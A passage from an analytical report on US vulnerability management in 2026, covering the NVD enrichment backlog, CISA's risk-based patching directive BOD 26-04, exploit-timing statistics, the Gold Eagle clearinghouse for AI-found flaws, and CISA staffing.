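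Dropping a duplicate severity score does users little harm, but leaving the affected products unnamed does a lot, because users' scanners then miss the flaw. NIST is building a console through which software makers can supply product names in the right format. In September it also held a public session, the *ITL AI Webinar* (2026), on using AI agents for enrichment. The Inspector General tried an AI model on severity scores and found it about as inconsistent as the human specialists. Supplying product names seems a better use for AI, because a reviewer can check a list of versions against the maker's advisory.

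On 12 August NIST asked the public how to modernise the database for the age of AI, and took comments until 13 October. Its questions include whether the current identifiers, product naming schemes and severity scores are good enough, according to ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026). If NIST changes the naming scheme, every scanner that uses the old one will have to change, so a quick replacement is unlikely.

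CISA published its own plan for the CVE programme on 23 September. It wants to move from a "Growth Era" to a "Quality Era" by improving the programme's governance, participation, infrastructure and records. Specialists quoted by Starks supported the aims but doubted the plan. Tom Alrich, who leads a group working on product identifiers, said that it does not address the large and growing share of new records that lack a machine-readable product name. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said that CISA could already measure many of its proposed indicators of success but does not publish them. Her complaint is fair, because without a starting figure nobody can tell whether the records have improved.

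CISA also stopped publishing its weekly bulletin of new flaws, which had run since early 2004 and gave each flaw a short description and a score. Geller (2026), in *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach*, reported that the agency did so because it was moving from ranking flaws by severity to ranking them by risk. At the autumn pace, the bulletin would have listed about 4,000 flaws a week, far more than any administrator could read.

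### Europe's database and numbers from AI firms

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, announced its own vulnerability database in 2025 and agreed to join the CVE programme in 2026. A second database could still give European defenders vulnerability data if US funding failed. But ENISA and NIST would duplicate work if they separately enriched records of the same flaws, as NIST and CISA, both US agencies, did using the same contractor. Gibson wants the two databases to form one federated system, so that users do not have to track two sets of identifiers.

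He also wants AI companies to become CVE Numbering Authorities, and said he would be surprised if Anthropic and OpenAI had not done so by the end of 2026. That would put the companies under the programme's rules and let them assign numbers to flaws in projects that have no authority of their own. It would not relieve the NVD, because assigning a number takes little of the total time. It could even add to the NVD's load, since Anthropic had 37,966 findings on its list by November and only 442 published flaws were credited to it. The companies also tend to rate flaws as more severe than maintainers do, so the maintainer should decide the final score.

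The proposal would help more if the CVE programme required a complete list of product names in NIST's format with each record. An AI company that has just found a flaw knows which code it searched and can often test which versions are affected. The requirement would make the companies that add to the volume also do the slowest part of the enrichment.

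## Binding Operational Directive 26-04: three days to patch

CISA has always set deadlines for federal agencies to fix the flaws in its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, and until 2026 most flaws had about the same deadline. On 10 June 2026 it issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which bases the deadline on the danger of the flaw and the position of the affected machine on the network. Agencies have three days to fix the worst cases and can leave the mildest until they next upgrade the machine. *BOD 26-04* (2026) cites attackers' use of AI as a reason for the change, though only as something that "may further narrow" the time between a patch and an attack.

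### The two orders it replaced

CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 19-02*, from 2019, gave agencies 15 days to fix a critical flaw and 30 days to fix a high-severity one, counted from when CISA's scans of their internet-facing systems first detected it. An agency that missed a deadline had three working days to return a plan explaining the delay and giving a new date. The directive set no deadline for flaws on machines inside the network, however severe.

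Binding Operational Directive 22-01 created the KEV catalogue in 2021 and covered internal machines too. Agencies had two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021. CISA's *BOD 22-01* explains that the agency turned away from severity scores because attackers had exploited fewer than 4% of all known flaws, but had exploited those quickly, 42% of them on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days.

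The old rules did not account for some obvious differences in risk. The 2019 order treated two critical flaws alike even if one was far easier to attack. The 2021 order gave agencies the same two weeks to patch a public web server as a machine in a locked-down internal network, and it required nothing until somebody had already used the flaw in an attack.

### Four questions

The new deadlines depend on four questions about each flaw on each machine:

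- **Is the machine publicly exposed?** It is if strangers can reach it over a public network, wherever it physically sits.
- **Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?**
- **Can an attacker automate the attack?** The answer is yes if software can reliably find the target, prepare the exploit, deliver it and run it.
- **Does the attacker gain partial or total control?** Total control includes access to all the information on the system.

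CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the outcome for all 16 combinations. "Triage" below means a forensic check for intruders, and "next upgrade" means the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild.

| Exposed? | Automatable? | Control | Not in KEV | In KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next upgrade | 14 days |
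| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and triage |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and triage |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and triage |

Agencies never have more than 14 days to patch a flaw in the catalogue, and they must always patch a flaw with three or more "yes" answers (counting total control as a yes) within three days. But an agency may leave even a flaw that gives total control of an internal machine unpatched for years if nobody has attacked it and nobody can automate the attack. Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days* reports CISA's reasoning that intruders usually take over the core of a network with the administrators' own tools and seldom need a product flaw there. Separate barriers and stronger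 logins are better defences inside the network.

CISA publishes the answers to three of the questions for every CVE identifier, so each agency only has to know which of its own machines can be reached from the internet. But Log4Shell showed how few organisations have a reliable inventory. The directive therefore requires agencies to identify and tag exposed machines, and to confirm their list of public addresses and domain names to CISA every quarter.

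The answer on automation is the one AI is most likely to change. If an AI model can adapt an attack to each victim, the attack may no longer need a person to do it. Changing that answer from no to yes shortens six of the eight deadlines it affects. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, already tells providers to assume that an attacker can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise (FedRAMP, 2026). If CISA's analysts made the same assumption, the deadline for many flaws would fall from 14 days to three.

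### One flaw on two servers

Suppose an agency runs the file-sharing program with the faulty login page on two servers, one public and one that only staff can reach. An attacker needs no password, can use the same script against every copy, and gains total control.

On the day the patch is released, nobody has reported an attack. The public server has three "yes" answers, so the agency must patch it within three days but does not have to look for intruders. The agency has 60 days to patch the internal server.

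Ten days later CISA learns of attacks and adds the flaw to the catalogue. The agency had 50 days left to patch the internal server and now has three. It must also check that server for a break-in. The public server should already be patched. If it isn't, it is a week overdue and needs the same check. Once CISA lists a flaw of this kind, agencies get no extra time for machines kept off the internet.

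Whether a machine is public or internal matters more if the attack is harder to automate, for example because the attacker first has to steal a password for each site. Once CISA lists such a flaw, agencies have three days to patch it on a public server and 14 days on an internal one.

ENKVA, a security newsletter, describes a similar pair of catalogue entries from the week after the order. The deadline was 14 days for a flaw in a Cisco network manager that an attacker could use only after logging in, and three days for a flaw in an editor for the website software Joomla that needed no login. CISA listed the Joomla flaw on 16 June, so its deadline fell on 19 June, a federal holiday.

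An agency can also get more time by disconnecting a server. If it takes the public server off the internet before CISA lists the flaw, it has 60 days to patch instead of three. Taking it off the internet after the listing is not enough, because internal servers then have the same three-day deadline. But Risky Bulletin's *In the age of AI, CISA changes federal patching rules* reports that an agency can extend the deadline by disconnecting a machine from the agency's own network until the machine can be updated.

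### Checking for intruders within 72 hours

Forensic triage applies to flaws that are in the catalogue and give an attacker total control, if the machine is exposed or the attacker can automate the attack. Some early accounts, including the law firm Wiley's client alert *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), said it was required only for flaws that meet all four conditions. CERT/CC's table is broader and covers many internal machines.

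CISA's guidance sets out the work by the hour, counted from the moment it adds the flaw to the catalogue. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* gives the steps:

- **Within 2 hours:** decide whether the flaw needs triage, call in the response team, and set up a way to talk that doesn't depend on the suspect network.
- **2 to 24 hours:** copy whatever a shutdown would erase, such as the contents of memory, collect the other evidence, and then patch.
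- **6 to 24 hours:** start containing the affected systems without destroying evidence or alerting the intruder.
- **24 to 48 hours:** look for access to accounts and data, movement to other machines, and anything left behind for a later return.
- **48 to 72 hours:** write a report with a timeline, the findings and the recommended next steps.

An administrator who patches and restarts a server before saving evidence may erase the only trace of the attack. Some of the SharePoint attackers in 2025 could work without leaving a file on disk. But saving the evidence takes time, and the server stays vulnerable in the meantime.

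The three-day deadline includes nights and weekends. One person working 1,800 hours a year covers about 35 hours of a 168-hour week, so an agency needs about five people to staff one post around the clock. An on-call rota is cheaper and probably enough for an agency with few exposed systems, but a small agency may be unable to staff even that.

### When the deadlines bind

Agencies had until 7 August 2026 to update their patching policies and must meet the deadlines from 7 December 2026, 180 days after the order. CISA was setting short deadlines before then. Risky Bulletin noticed that new catalogue entries had carried three-day deadlines for more than a month before June. In October, CISA gave agencies until that Thursday to fix exploited flaws in the web language PHP (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

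Because of the order, FedRAMP brought forward its own risk-based patching rules, which it had planned to make compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period into 2028. It now requires them from 7 December 2026, and will revoke the certification of any cloud service that does not follow them after 7 March 2027. A provider that loses certification could also lose its federal customers. The 2021 order, by contrast, made agencies report on the catalogue's flaws but did not penalise those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

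### What "minus seven days" means

The best-known evidence for patching quickly comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which estimates how long attackers take to exploit a flaw. Its average fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 32 days in 2021–22 and five days in 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*. It then fell to minus one day in 2024 and an estimated minus seven in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) takes the latest figure to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

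Kutscher does not set out the calculation, but zero-days must enter the average as negative numbers. The average therefore combines how long attackers keep a zero-day to themselves with how fast they turn a published patch into an attack. A patching deadline can fall before the first attack only when attackers work from a published patch.

Mandiant's sample for 2023 shows how much the mixture hides. Of 138 attacked flaws disclosed that year, 97 were zero-days and attackers first used the other 41 after the patch, according to matthewnichols (2024), in *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, a post on Google's security forum. Suppose the zero-days came under attack ten days before the patch on average, and the others 40 days after it. The overall average is then about five days, as Mandiant reported. It can fall to minus seven, with the same mix of flaws, in two very different ways:

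- Attackers use zero-days for 27 days before the patch instead of ten, and take just as long as before to exploit patched flaws.
- Attackers use zero-days for the same ten days, but now exploit patched flaws on the day of the patch.

In the first case, faster patching would do no more good than it did in 2023. In the second, a two-week deadline would fall after the first attack on every flaw. The truth is probably somewhere between, and the average alone can't show where. Growth in the number of zero-days does not explain the fall, since Google counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026).

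AI does not explain it either. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most intrusions still come from ordinary human and system failures. The expectation that AI will shorten the time further rests on tests such as Anthropic's, in which Claude Mythos Preview turned a published fix into a working exploit in less than a day.

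Among the flaws that attackers first exploited after a patch in 2023, the first attack was most likely to come within a month, and nearly all came within six months, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. This is a strong argument against patching every 60 days, but a weaker one for a three-day limit over a 14-day limit.

CISA's figures from the 2021 order allow a rough estimate of the difference between a three-day and a two-week deadline. Of the flaws that were attacked, half were first attacked within two days of disclosure, and another quarter between then and day 28. If the first attacks in that quarter were spread evenly, about one attacked flaw in ten was first attacked between day 3 and day 14. Patching those flaws within three days would have prevented the first attack, but patching them at two weeks would have been too late.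 The figures are several years old, and the share may be larger now.

CISA adds a flaw to the catalogue only after it has evidence of an attack, so no deadline for a listed flaw can prevent the first attack. As with SharePoint, the deadline protects only the machines that attackers have not reached yet. The only three-day deadline in the table that could prevent the first attack is the one for exposed machines with an unlisted flaw. That may be the order's most useful change, because an agency no longer has to wait for someone else to be attacked.

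### How fast organisations patch

Organisations typically take far longer than three days to patch. Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which CISA officials cited when they announced the order, found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue that affected them, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix was 43 days, up from 32, and the median organisation had 16 such flaws to fix, up from 11, according to CISO Platform. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* calls the 43 days a mean, but CISA's officials and CISO Platform call it a median.

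These numbers are more consistent with a fixed capacity to patch than with a collapse in effort. An organisation that fixed 38% of 11 flaws finished about four, and so did one that fixed 26% of 16. Multiplying a share by a median is only approximate, and many of the other flaws were probably fixed on some machines but not all. Still, if organisations can finish only about four a year, a shorter deadline won't raise that number by itself. They also need more staff or less other work.

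The evidence for federal agencies is less direct. CISA credits its first patching order, from 2015, with a substantial fall in the number of critical flaws left open for more than 30 days. That order came with weekly scan results and monthly progress reports, so agencies improved under regular monitoring. However, two months after CISA's deadline for patching Log4j, Iranian attackers entered one agency through a server it had not patched. One missed server is little evidence of how well agencies patch on average, but it can let attackers into an agency that has patched all its others.

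### Are three days realistic?

Wiley's alert calls CISA's timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue at CISA and is now at the security firm runZero, said on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet a three-day deadline. He also expects three-day deadlines to be frequent.

CISA replies that few flaws will need patching that quickly. Chris Butera, its acting head of cybersecurity, told reporters that at one large agency only 1% of flaws had to be patched within three days, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade. CyberScoop attributes those percentages to the single agency, but AFCEA reported them as a finding about federal agencies in general, which would be much stronger evidence. Butera said CISA had not chosen a 24-hour deadline because it had considered what agencies could manage.

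If those percentages hold, 60 flaws can wait for every urgent one. An agency that saves half an hour on each postponed flaw gains 30 hours for the urgent one. That should be enough for most patches, but it might not cover both a patch and a forensic check on several servers.

The saving is probably smaller than that, because CISA's old orders did not require most of the postponed work. An internal flaw that nobody had attacked had no deadline under either order, and CISA told agencies in its guidance on the 2021 order that they did not have to fix every flaw. Postponing such a fix saves time only if the agency's own policy had required it. The new rules extend only a few existing deadlines, mainly from 15 or 30 days to 60 for severe flaws on public machines that give attackers partial control and are hard to exploit automatically. Many other flaws now have shorter deadlines, and some internal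 flaws have a deadline for the first time.

Civilian agencies also have fewer staff. AFCEA's report mentions severe cuts to their budgets and personnel, and Risky Bulletin pointed out in June that CISA had gone more than a year without a director. The directive may still be worth having, since an understaffed agency needs a rule for what to leave undone. But its success depends on agencies leaving low-risk flaws alone, which auditors and nervous managers may resist.

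A company that copies the federal schedule could end up worse off than one that ignores it. Wiley's lawyers worry that people will treat the table as a standard for everyone, though the directive applies to contractors only through their contracts. The four questions work well for a hospital or a bank, but the three-day deadline depends on CISA having already answered most of them and on someone being on duty to act on the answer.

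### Updates that break things and machines nobody can update

Administrators test patches because an update can stop a service people depend on, and three days leaves little time for testing. CISA will remove a flaw from the catalogue if the software maker's update does more harm than the flaw.

The SharePoint attacks allow a rough estimate of when to patch without testing first. Attackers are known to have broken into about one in 25 of the exposed servers. If cleaning up after a break-in takes 80 hours, each unpatched server carries about three hours of expected cleanup. If undoing a bad update takes eight hours, patching without a test is better unless roughly 40% or more of updates fail. Attackers ever use only about 1.4% of flaws, so for an ordinary flaw, testing first is better if even 0.6% of updates fail. The estimate leaves out stolen data and lost service, but the gap between 40%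 and 0.6% is large enough to justify patching attacked flaws immediately and testing updates for the rest.

Industrial equipment is harder to patch. Engineers in power stations and water plants install updates during planned maintenance so that a failed update doesn't stop a running process, as Parsons explains for the training organisation SANS. Older machines may have no update available because their makers no longer support them. CISA gave no waivers under the 2021 order. An agency that could not patch a machine in time had to isolate it or take it off the network so that attackers could not reach the software.

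Isolation works well only for machines that can do their job without exchanging data with others. Another option is to block the attack and patch later. FedRAMP lets cloud providers postpone the full fix if they reduce the danger until an attacker can no longer automate the attack or reach the flaw from the internet. After React2Shell, hosting firms' blocking rules protected many sites within hours, although researchers kept finding ways around them. A block should therefore have an end date, so that it doesn't become the permanent repair.

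The Maryland Department of Information Technology's *Binding Operational Directive* (2026) sets a more forgiving rule for state agencies. An agency that learns of a flaw on a public system usually has seven days to patch it, disconnect it, ask for an extension or formally accept the risk. Accepting the risk could become an easy way out, but it records who made the decision. Under CISA's order, an agency in serious difficulty has to contact CISA and work out an arrangement.

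Wiley notes in its alert that CISA's guidance does not cover flaws that have no patch or flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them. CISA adds a flaw to the catalogue only when there is a clear remedy, so some zero-days will stay off it while they do the most damage. Late listing does not change the patching deadline for an exposed, automatable flaw that gives total control, which is three days either way. But the duty to look for intruders begins only when CISA lists the flaw, so if CISA misses the attacks, an agency can patch on time and leave an intruder inside.

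### What the order asks of CISA

CISA now has to keep three answers up to date for every flaw on the CVE list. KEV status needs no extra work, but an analyst or software has to judge whether an attack can be automated and how much control it gives the attacker. If that takes an analyst five minutes a flaw, the autumn's 17,000 new flaws a month would require about 1,400 hours of work a month, or nine or ten full-time staff. Software could draft most of the answers from the maker's description. But errors matter more than they used to, because one wrong answer can cause every agency a weekend of needless work or give them 14 days to patch a flaw that needed patching in three.

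The catalogue needs the same care. CISA says it lists a flaw within 24 hours of learning about an attack. After the SharePoint attacks, it listed the wrong flaw for two days, an error that is minor when agencies have two weeks to patch but serious when they have three days.

CISA has offered to help agencies with triage. At the catalogue's 2026 pace of about 360 new flaws a year, an agency that runs one in 20 of the affected products would be affected by 18. If half of those need triage, and each takes three people three days, the agency would spend about 650 hours a year on it. CISA would need about seven investigators to take on a fifth of that work for a hundred agencies. It could need far more, because the requests will come together.

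A single flaw in a product that all the agencies use would overwhelm those seven investigators. If 20 of the hundred agencies asked for help at once, the work would take 1,440 hours and be due within three days. That would require 48 people, even at ten hours a day. CISA could not keep the other 41 on standby for such a week, so it needs to sign agreements in advance with private forensic firms that it can call in within hours.

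## Gold Eagle: a US clearinghouse for AI-found flaws, and the staff behind it

In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, President Trump told CISA to release binding operational directives, and it issued Directive 26-04 eight days later. The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies, software makers and operators of critical infrastructure could share the flaws that AI finds and coordinate repairs. The government launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July. Participation is voluntary, and much of the work falls to CISA, which lost about a third of its staff in 2025.

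### What the order required

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury 30 days to form the clearinghouse. The Treasury had to consult CISA; the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House; and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps defend government networks. The clearinghouse was to keep participants from scanning the same software twice, find and confirm flaws, prioritize repairs, and help distribute patches. The deadline passed on 2 July, 12 days before the launch. Between those dates, an opinion piece in CyberScoop warned that haste might produce something that "functions like a committee" and stalls at the hard part.

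The order provided no new funding. Trump told the White House budget office to look for existing grants that could go to developers of AI tools for detecting flaws, but gave no similar instruction about the people who fix those flaws. The government's personnel office had 60 days to widen a hiring route for cybersecurity specialists.

The order also has the NSA's director decide which AI models are good enough at hacking to need special handling. Developers may volunteer to show those models to the government up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. This part of the order does not authorise compulsory licensing. But the administration had recently forced Anthropic to take its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos models offline over security worries, then relented weeks later, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Companies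 will probably consider that episode when deciding whether to volunteer.

### What the White House announced

The White House (2026) named the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War, which includes the NSA, as the agencies behind Gold Eagle. It said the clearinghouse ran on existing government powers and resources and had already begun to take in and rank reports. Officials told reporters that Gold Eagle is based in the Treasury. Large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, which helps to explain the choice.

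The White House did not say which agency runs Gold Eagle from day to day, which companies take part, or how the government will protect details of unpatched flaws, as The Next Web's *The White House's Gold Eagle wants to patch cyber flaws* pointed out. Anthropic had agreed in June to join. The law firm behind Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) found other gaps that matter to a company's lawyers:

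- how the clearinghouse will choose which software to test
- how long findings will stay among participants before anyone else hears of them
- whether a software maker that finds a flaw may tell its own customers
- what participants must promise about writing or installing patches

In September, the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) described the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as joint managers of Gold Eagle. It is still unclear whom a software maker should call when two of them disagree.

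### From report to patch

Gold Eagle is software that takes in AI-generated reports in bulk, discards duplicates and checks the rest. Reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure then open a case in VINCE, an existing website for reporting flaws, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). Officials at first presented VINCE as the way into Gold Eagle, but in August CISA described the two as separate. A researcher who has found one flaw by hand should still go straight to VINCE.

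Before any reports come in, the clearinghouse is meant to stop participants from scanning the same code. The saving in computing is modest. Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000, so if five companies had each run the same search, coordination would have saved less than $80,000. Coordination can also save maintainers from reading the same report five times, which matters more. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on disclosing and handling flaws, argues in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that the scheme can coordinate only its own participants and that researchers elsewhere will go on scanning whatever they like.

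Scanning a program twice also helps estimate how many flaws remain unfound. Suppose one search finds 40 flaws, a separate search finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second search found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30%. If it found the same share of all the program's flaws, the total is about 100. The two searches found 58 between them, which leaves about 42. Similar AI models tend to find the same flaws, so the true remainder is probably larger. A clearinghouse that allowed only one scan of each program could not make this estimate, so it should probably pay for two scans of the most important software.

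Specialists disagree about the value of the next step, confirming flaws. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that the worry about false reports was "probably a bit outdated", because organisations had become better at sorting real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. The curl team's experience with Anthropic's reports suggests otherwise. Both could be right if the organisations that sort reports well are companies that can afford to do so.

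The clearinghouse then has to rank the flaws. At a conference in August, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization". Moussouris objects that one patching order from a central office cannot be right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. She says the answers to two or three of the four questions in CISA's patching directive depend on the organisation. That seems too many, because CISA itself publishes the answers to three. But the remaining question, whether strangers can reach the machine, can shorten a deadline from 60 days to three. A central ranking is more useful to the people writing patches, who need to know which flaw to fix first for everyone.

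Government and industry engineers are then supposed to work on the fixes together, but officials have not said how many engineers there are. When they spoke to reporters in July, reports of flaws were already coming in, but the system for getting them to the people who need them without leaks was still being built. Cybersecurity Dive found more support among specialists for distributing fixes than for any other part of the plan. Government agencies know which industries foreign spies and criminals are targeting. They could also publicise patches that users have written for old software versions the maker no longer supports, and suggest other protection for industrial machines that cannot be patched.

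### VINCE and VINCE-NT

CERT/CC built VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment, in 2020 with funding from CISA. The person who reports a flaw, the software's maker and a coordinator can work on the same case there, so the coordinator no longer has to relay their messages by email. This helps most when a flaw affects many makers.

CERT/CC's staff do not necessarily take on every case that is opened. According to CERT/CC, their reasons for getting involved include a flaw in a shared component, a maker who has been silent for about two weeks, a risk of nationwide damage, and a reporter who wants to stay anonymous. When a user whom CERT/CC has no existing reason to trust asks to join a software maker's group, two people also have to verify the request. This is sensible because an impostor could read about unpatched flaws, but the checks take longer when hundreds of small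 projects arrive together.

On 17 September 2026 CISA switched to a successor, VINCE-NT (for "New Technology"), which it hosts and manages itself. Poireault (2026), in *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation*, lists the improvements as a simpler reporting form, better tools for ranking reports, automated steps in publishing advisories, and statistics on cases. The status information in advisories also follows common machine-readable formats more closely, so other software can use it more easily. CISA planned to move active cases to VINCE-NT over the following weeks, with a coordinator contacting the people involved in each. Closed cases stay in the old system.

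CISA has not explained how much of this is automatic, and it had not answered questions about the automation and the security improvements when *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026) was published. Software can compare a new report with earlier ones, sort it, fill in a template and track how long a case has been open. A person still has to decide whether a disputed flaw is real, find a contact at a company that has not responded, persuade competing makers to agree on a publication date, and judge whether attacks justify publishing sooner.

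In July the Software Engineering Institute, CERT/CC's parent, expected VINCE to rank AI-generated reports and deliver them to CERT/CC's analysts. Moussouris warned that CERT/CC could not afford enough analysts and that reports might wait weeks or months. Nine weeks after the launch, CISA told people to send their reports to its own platform. If Gold Eagle now feeds VINCE-NT, as seems likely, the shortage of analysts is a problem for CISA too.

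### Doubts about the design

Gold Eagle cannot force a company to fix a flaw. No other coordinator can either, so CERT/CC and CISA put pressure on companies by threatening to publish flaws after a deadline. The White House has not said whether Gold Eagle will set a similar deadline. Without one, a company could join, receive early warning of flaws in its own products and leave them unrepaired while the other participants kept quiet. Publishing a deadline would cost the government nothing, and the 45 days that CISA already uses is an obvious starting point.

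Critics also see little need for another coordinator. The Linux Foundation has set up Akrites, with support from Anthropic and Microsoft, to help open-source projects handle reports. Chainguard runs a similar project called Athena with Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase, Cybersecurity Dive reported at the launch. IBM and Red Hat sell fixes through Lightwell. California announced its own AI defence programme in August. Alex Stamos, security chief at the coding-security firm Corridor, said the private sector was already "doing a great job" and that Congress had given any government role to CISA, which needed its staff and partnerships back.

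CISA answers that Gold Eagle supplements the private schemes rather than replacing them, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, but that does not tell a maintainer whom to contact. Lorenc expects some kind of flowchart showing who should hear about a flaw and in what order. A national body would be a good choice to draw it up, because none of the private schemes can decide this for the others.

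The hardest objection to answer is that Gold Eagle may not get more flaws fixed. Moussouris wrote in July that "bug identification was never the bottleneck", and by November maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported. If Gold Eagle only confirms and ranks flaws faster, the same volunteers will face a longer queue of repairs. It can shorten the queue by removing duplicates and false reports, or by supplying engineers who write patches. The engineers are the more valuable contribution, but officials have said the least about them.

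The government has described what Gold Eagle does but does not appear to have published any results, such as the number of reports received, flaws confirmed or patches released. Moussouris had urged officials to measure repair rates and the time to patch before they started, since otherwise nobody would know whether the scheme helped. VINCE-NT already collects statistics on cases, so CISA could publish monthly figures for new cases, closed cases, the backlog and the average wait with little extra work.

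### CISA's staff

CISA had about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 and about 2,400 a year later, according to press reports at the time. Some took the government's offers to resign or retire early, and the administration dismissed others. In September 2026 the agency was preparing to hire roughly 250 people to rebuild core teams (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). That would replace about a quarter of the people it lost. If they need as long to train as the NVD's new analysts did, they will not be fully useful until the spring of 2027.

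*CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 23 October, five weeks after the switch to VINCE-NT, that Lindsey Cerkovnik, the branch chief for vulnerability response and coordination, had decided to leave. In August she had said that the CVE programme "will find a way to scale", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Her departure does not disprove that, but coordinators depend on knowing whom to call at hundreds of companies, as Vercel's React2Shell response showed, and a new chief will need time to build up those contacts.

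Over the same period, new flaws grew from about 48,000 in 2025 to a likely 125,000 in 2026. That is about 14 flaws per CISA employee in 2025, based on staff at the start of that year, and 52 in 2026, based on a staff of 2,400. The new hires would lower the 2026 figure only to 47. The comparison is crude because most CISA employees never handle a flaw report, and the agency does not publish how many do.

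The load on coordinators is easier to estimate from the work itself. Suppose that 850 reports a month reach Gold Eagle, equal to one in 20 of the flaws now joining the CVE list. An analyst needs an hour to check a report and ten more hours for each one that becomes a case. Software might cut the check to six minutes. At 150 working hours a month, the work needs this many people:

| Share of reports that become cases | Manual checks | Automated checks |
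|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 11 | 6 |
| Half | 34 | 29 |

Automation reduces the staff needed by about five people in either row. Better reports triple the manual workload because more of them lead to real cases that staff have to coordinate. If Lorenc is right that AI-generated reports are improving, Gold Eagle will need more people and its automated checks will matter less.

Those numbers are manageable for an agency that is hiring 250 people. But if Gold Eagle received a fifth of all new flaws, the lower row would rise to 136 people with manual checks and 116 with automated ones. Lorenc thinks that most people will keep reporting directly to software makers and turn to the government only when a flaw needs national coordination. That may be the best outcome for CISA, which could then plan for about 30 coordinators and an agreement to borrow CERT/CC's analysts when one flaw affects hundreds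 of makers.

### Will companies report their flaws?

A company that reports a flaw in its own systems also gives the government evidence against itself. A cybersecurity lawyer quoted in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) warned that banks using Gold Eagle could expose themselves to regulators or lawsuits. The risk is greater because Gold Eagle is in the Treasury, the same department as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The fear has some basis, since the Federal Trade Commission threatened legal action over Log4Shell.

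The main legal protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields companies from some lawsuits and from regulatory action over the threat information they share. In February 2026 Congress extended it only until 30 September. An official told reporters in July that without a longer renewal the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged". The law firm Wiley advises companies unsure of the law's coverage to look for protection in the terms for joining Gold Eagle. The government could make this easier by publishing standard terms that bar regulators from using a report against the company that sent it.

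Companies also have to trust the government to keep the reports secret. Moussouris calls a central store of unpatched flaws a "bug jackpot", because one break-in would give an attacker what would otherwise take a thousand break-ins. She also notes that some of CISA's cloud access keys sat in a public code repository for six months. CISA could limit the damage from a theft by deleting working exploits once a maker has confirmed a flaw, and by storing only a hash of any report the maker already has in full.

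### Flaws that governments keep

Spies can use an unpatched flaw to enter a foreign network, but they lose that access once the software's maker fixes it. The NSA therefore has a reason to keep some flaws secret, but it also helps defend against them. It was one of the five agencies behind the July advice to software makers on handling vulnerability reports, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. Britain's NCSC has a similar conflict because it is part of GCHQ.

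US officials settle such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a 2017 White House charter, an agency that discovers a flaw unknown to the public submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA. Other agencies, including the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security, then say whether they have an interest in it. A board weighs the flaw's value for spying, law enforcement or military operations against how widely people use the software and how much harm an attack could do. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government normally tells the software's maker within seven business days. If the board decides to keep it secret, it reviews that decision every year.

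The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 showed the danger of keeping a software flaw secret. The NSA had built an attack tool around a flaw in Windows and used it for years. Thieves published the tool, and attackers then used it to spread WannaCry, which disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it.

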